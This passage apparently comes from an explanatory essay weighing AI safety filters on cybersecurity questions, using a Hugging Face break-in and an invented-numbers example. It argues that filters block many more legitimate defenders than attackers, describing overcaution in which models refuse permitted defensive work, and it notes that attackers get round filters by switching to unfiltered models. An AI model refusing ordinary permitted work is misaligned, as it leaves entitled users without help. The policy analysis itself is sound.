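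The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides. Safeguards delayed the investigators, but the models that broke in were running without safeguards. OpenAI concludes in a technical report that the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the same kind of filter that delayed the investigators could have prevented the break-in.

Even an accurate filter will block more defenders than attackers, because there are many more defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a model about a type of attack and 100 of them intend to use it. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers and only 5% of the defenders will block 90 attackers and 495 defenders. If each blocked defender loses an hour finding another tool, defenders lose 495 hours in total. If half of the blocked attackers give up and the rest download another model, the filter has prevented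 45 attacks. Most people would accept that trade. They might not if nearly all the attackers could switch models as easily as Hugging Face did, or if some of the 495 defenders were responding to a break-in at a hospital.

Better downloadable models make it easier for attackers and defenders to switch, which reduces the good and the harm the filter does. The exception is work that only the most capable commercial models can do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model after tests showed critical hacking abilities. An attacker who can't get those abilities elsewhere is stopped if the model refuses, and so is a defender without approved access.
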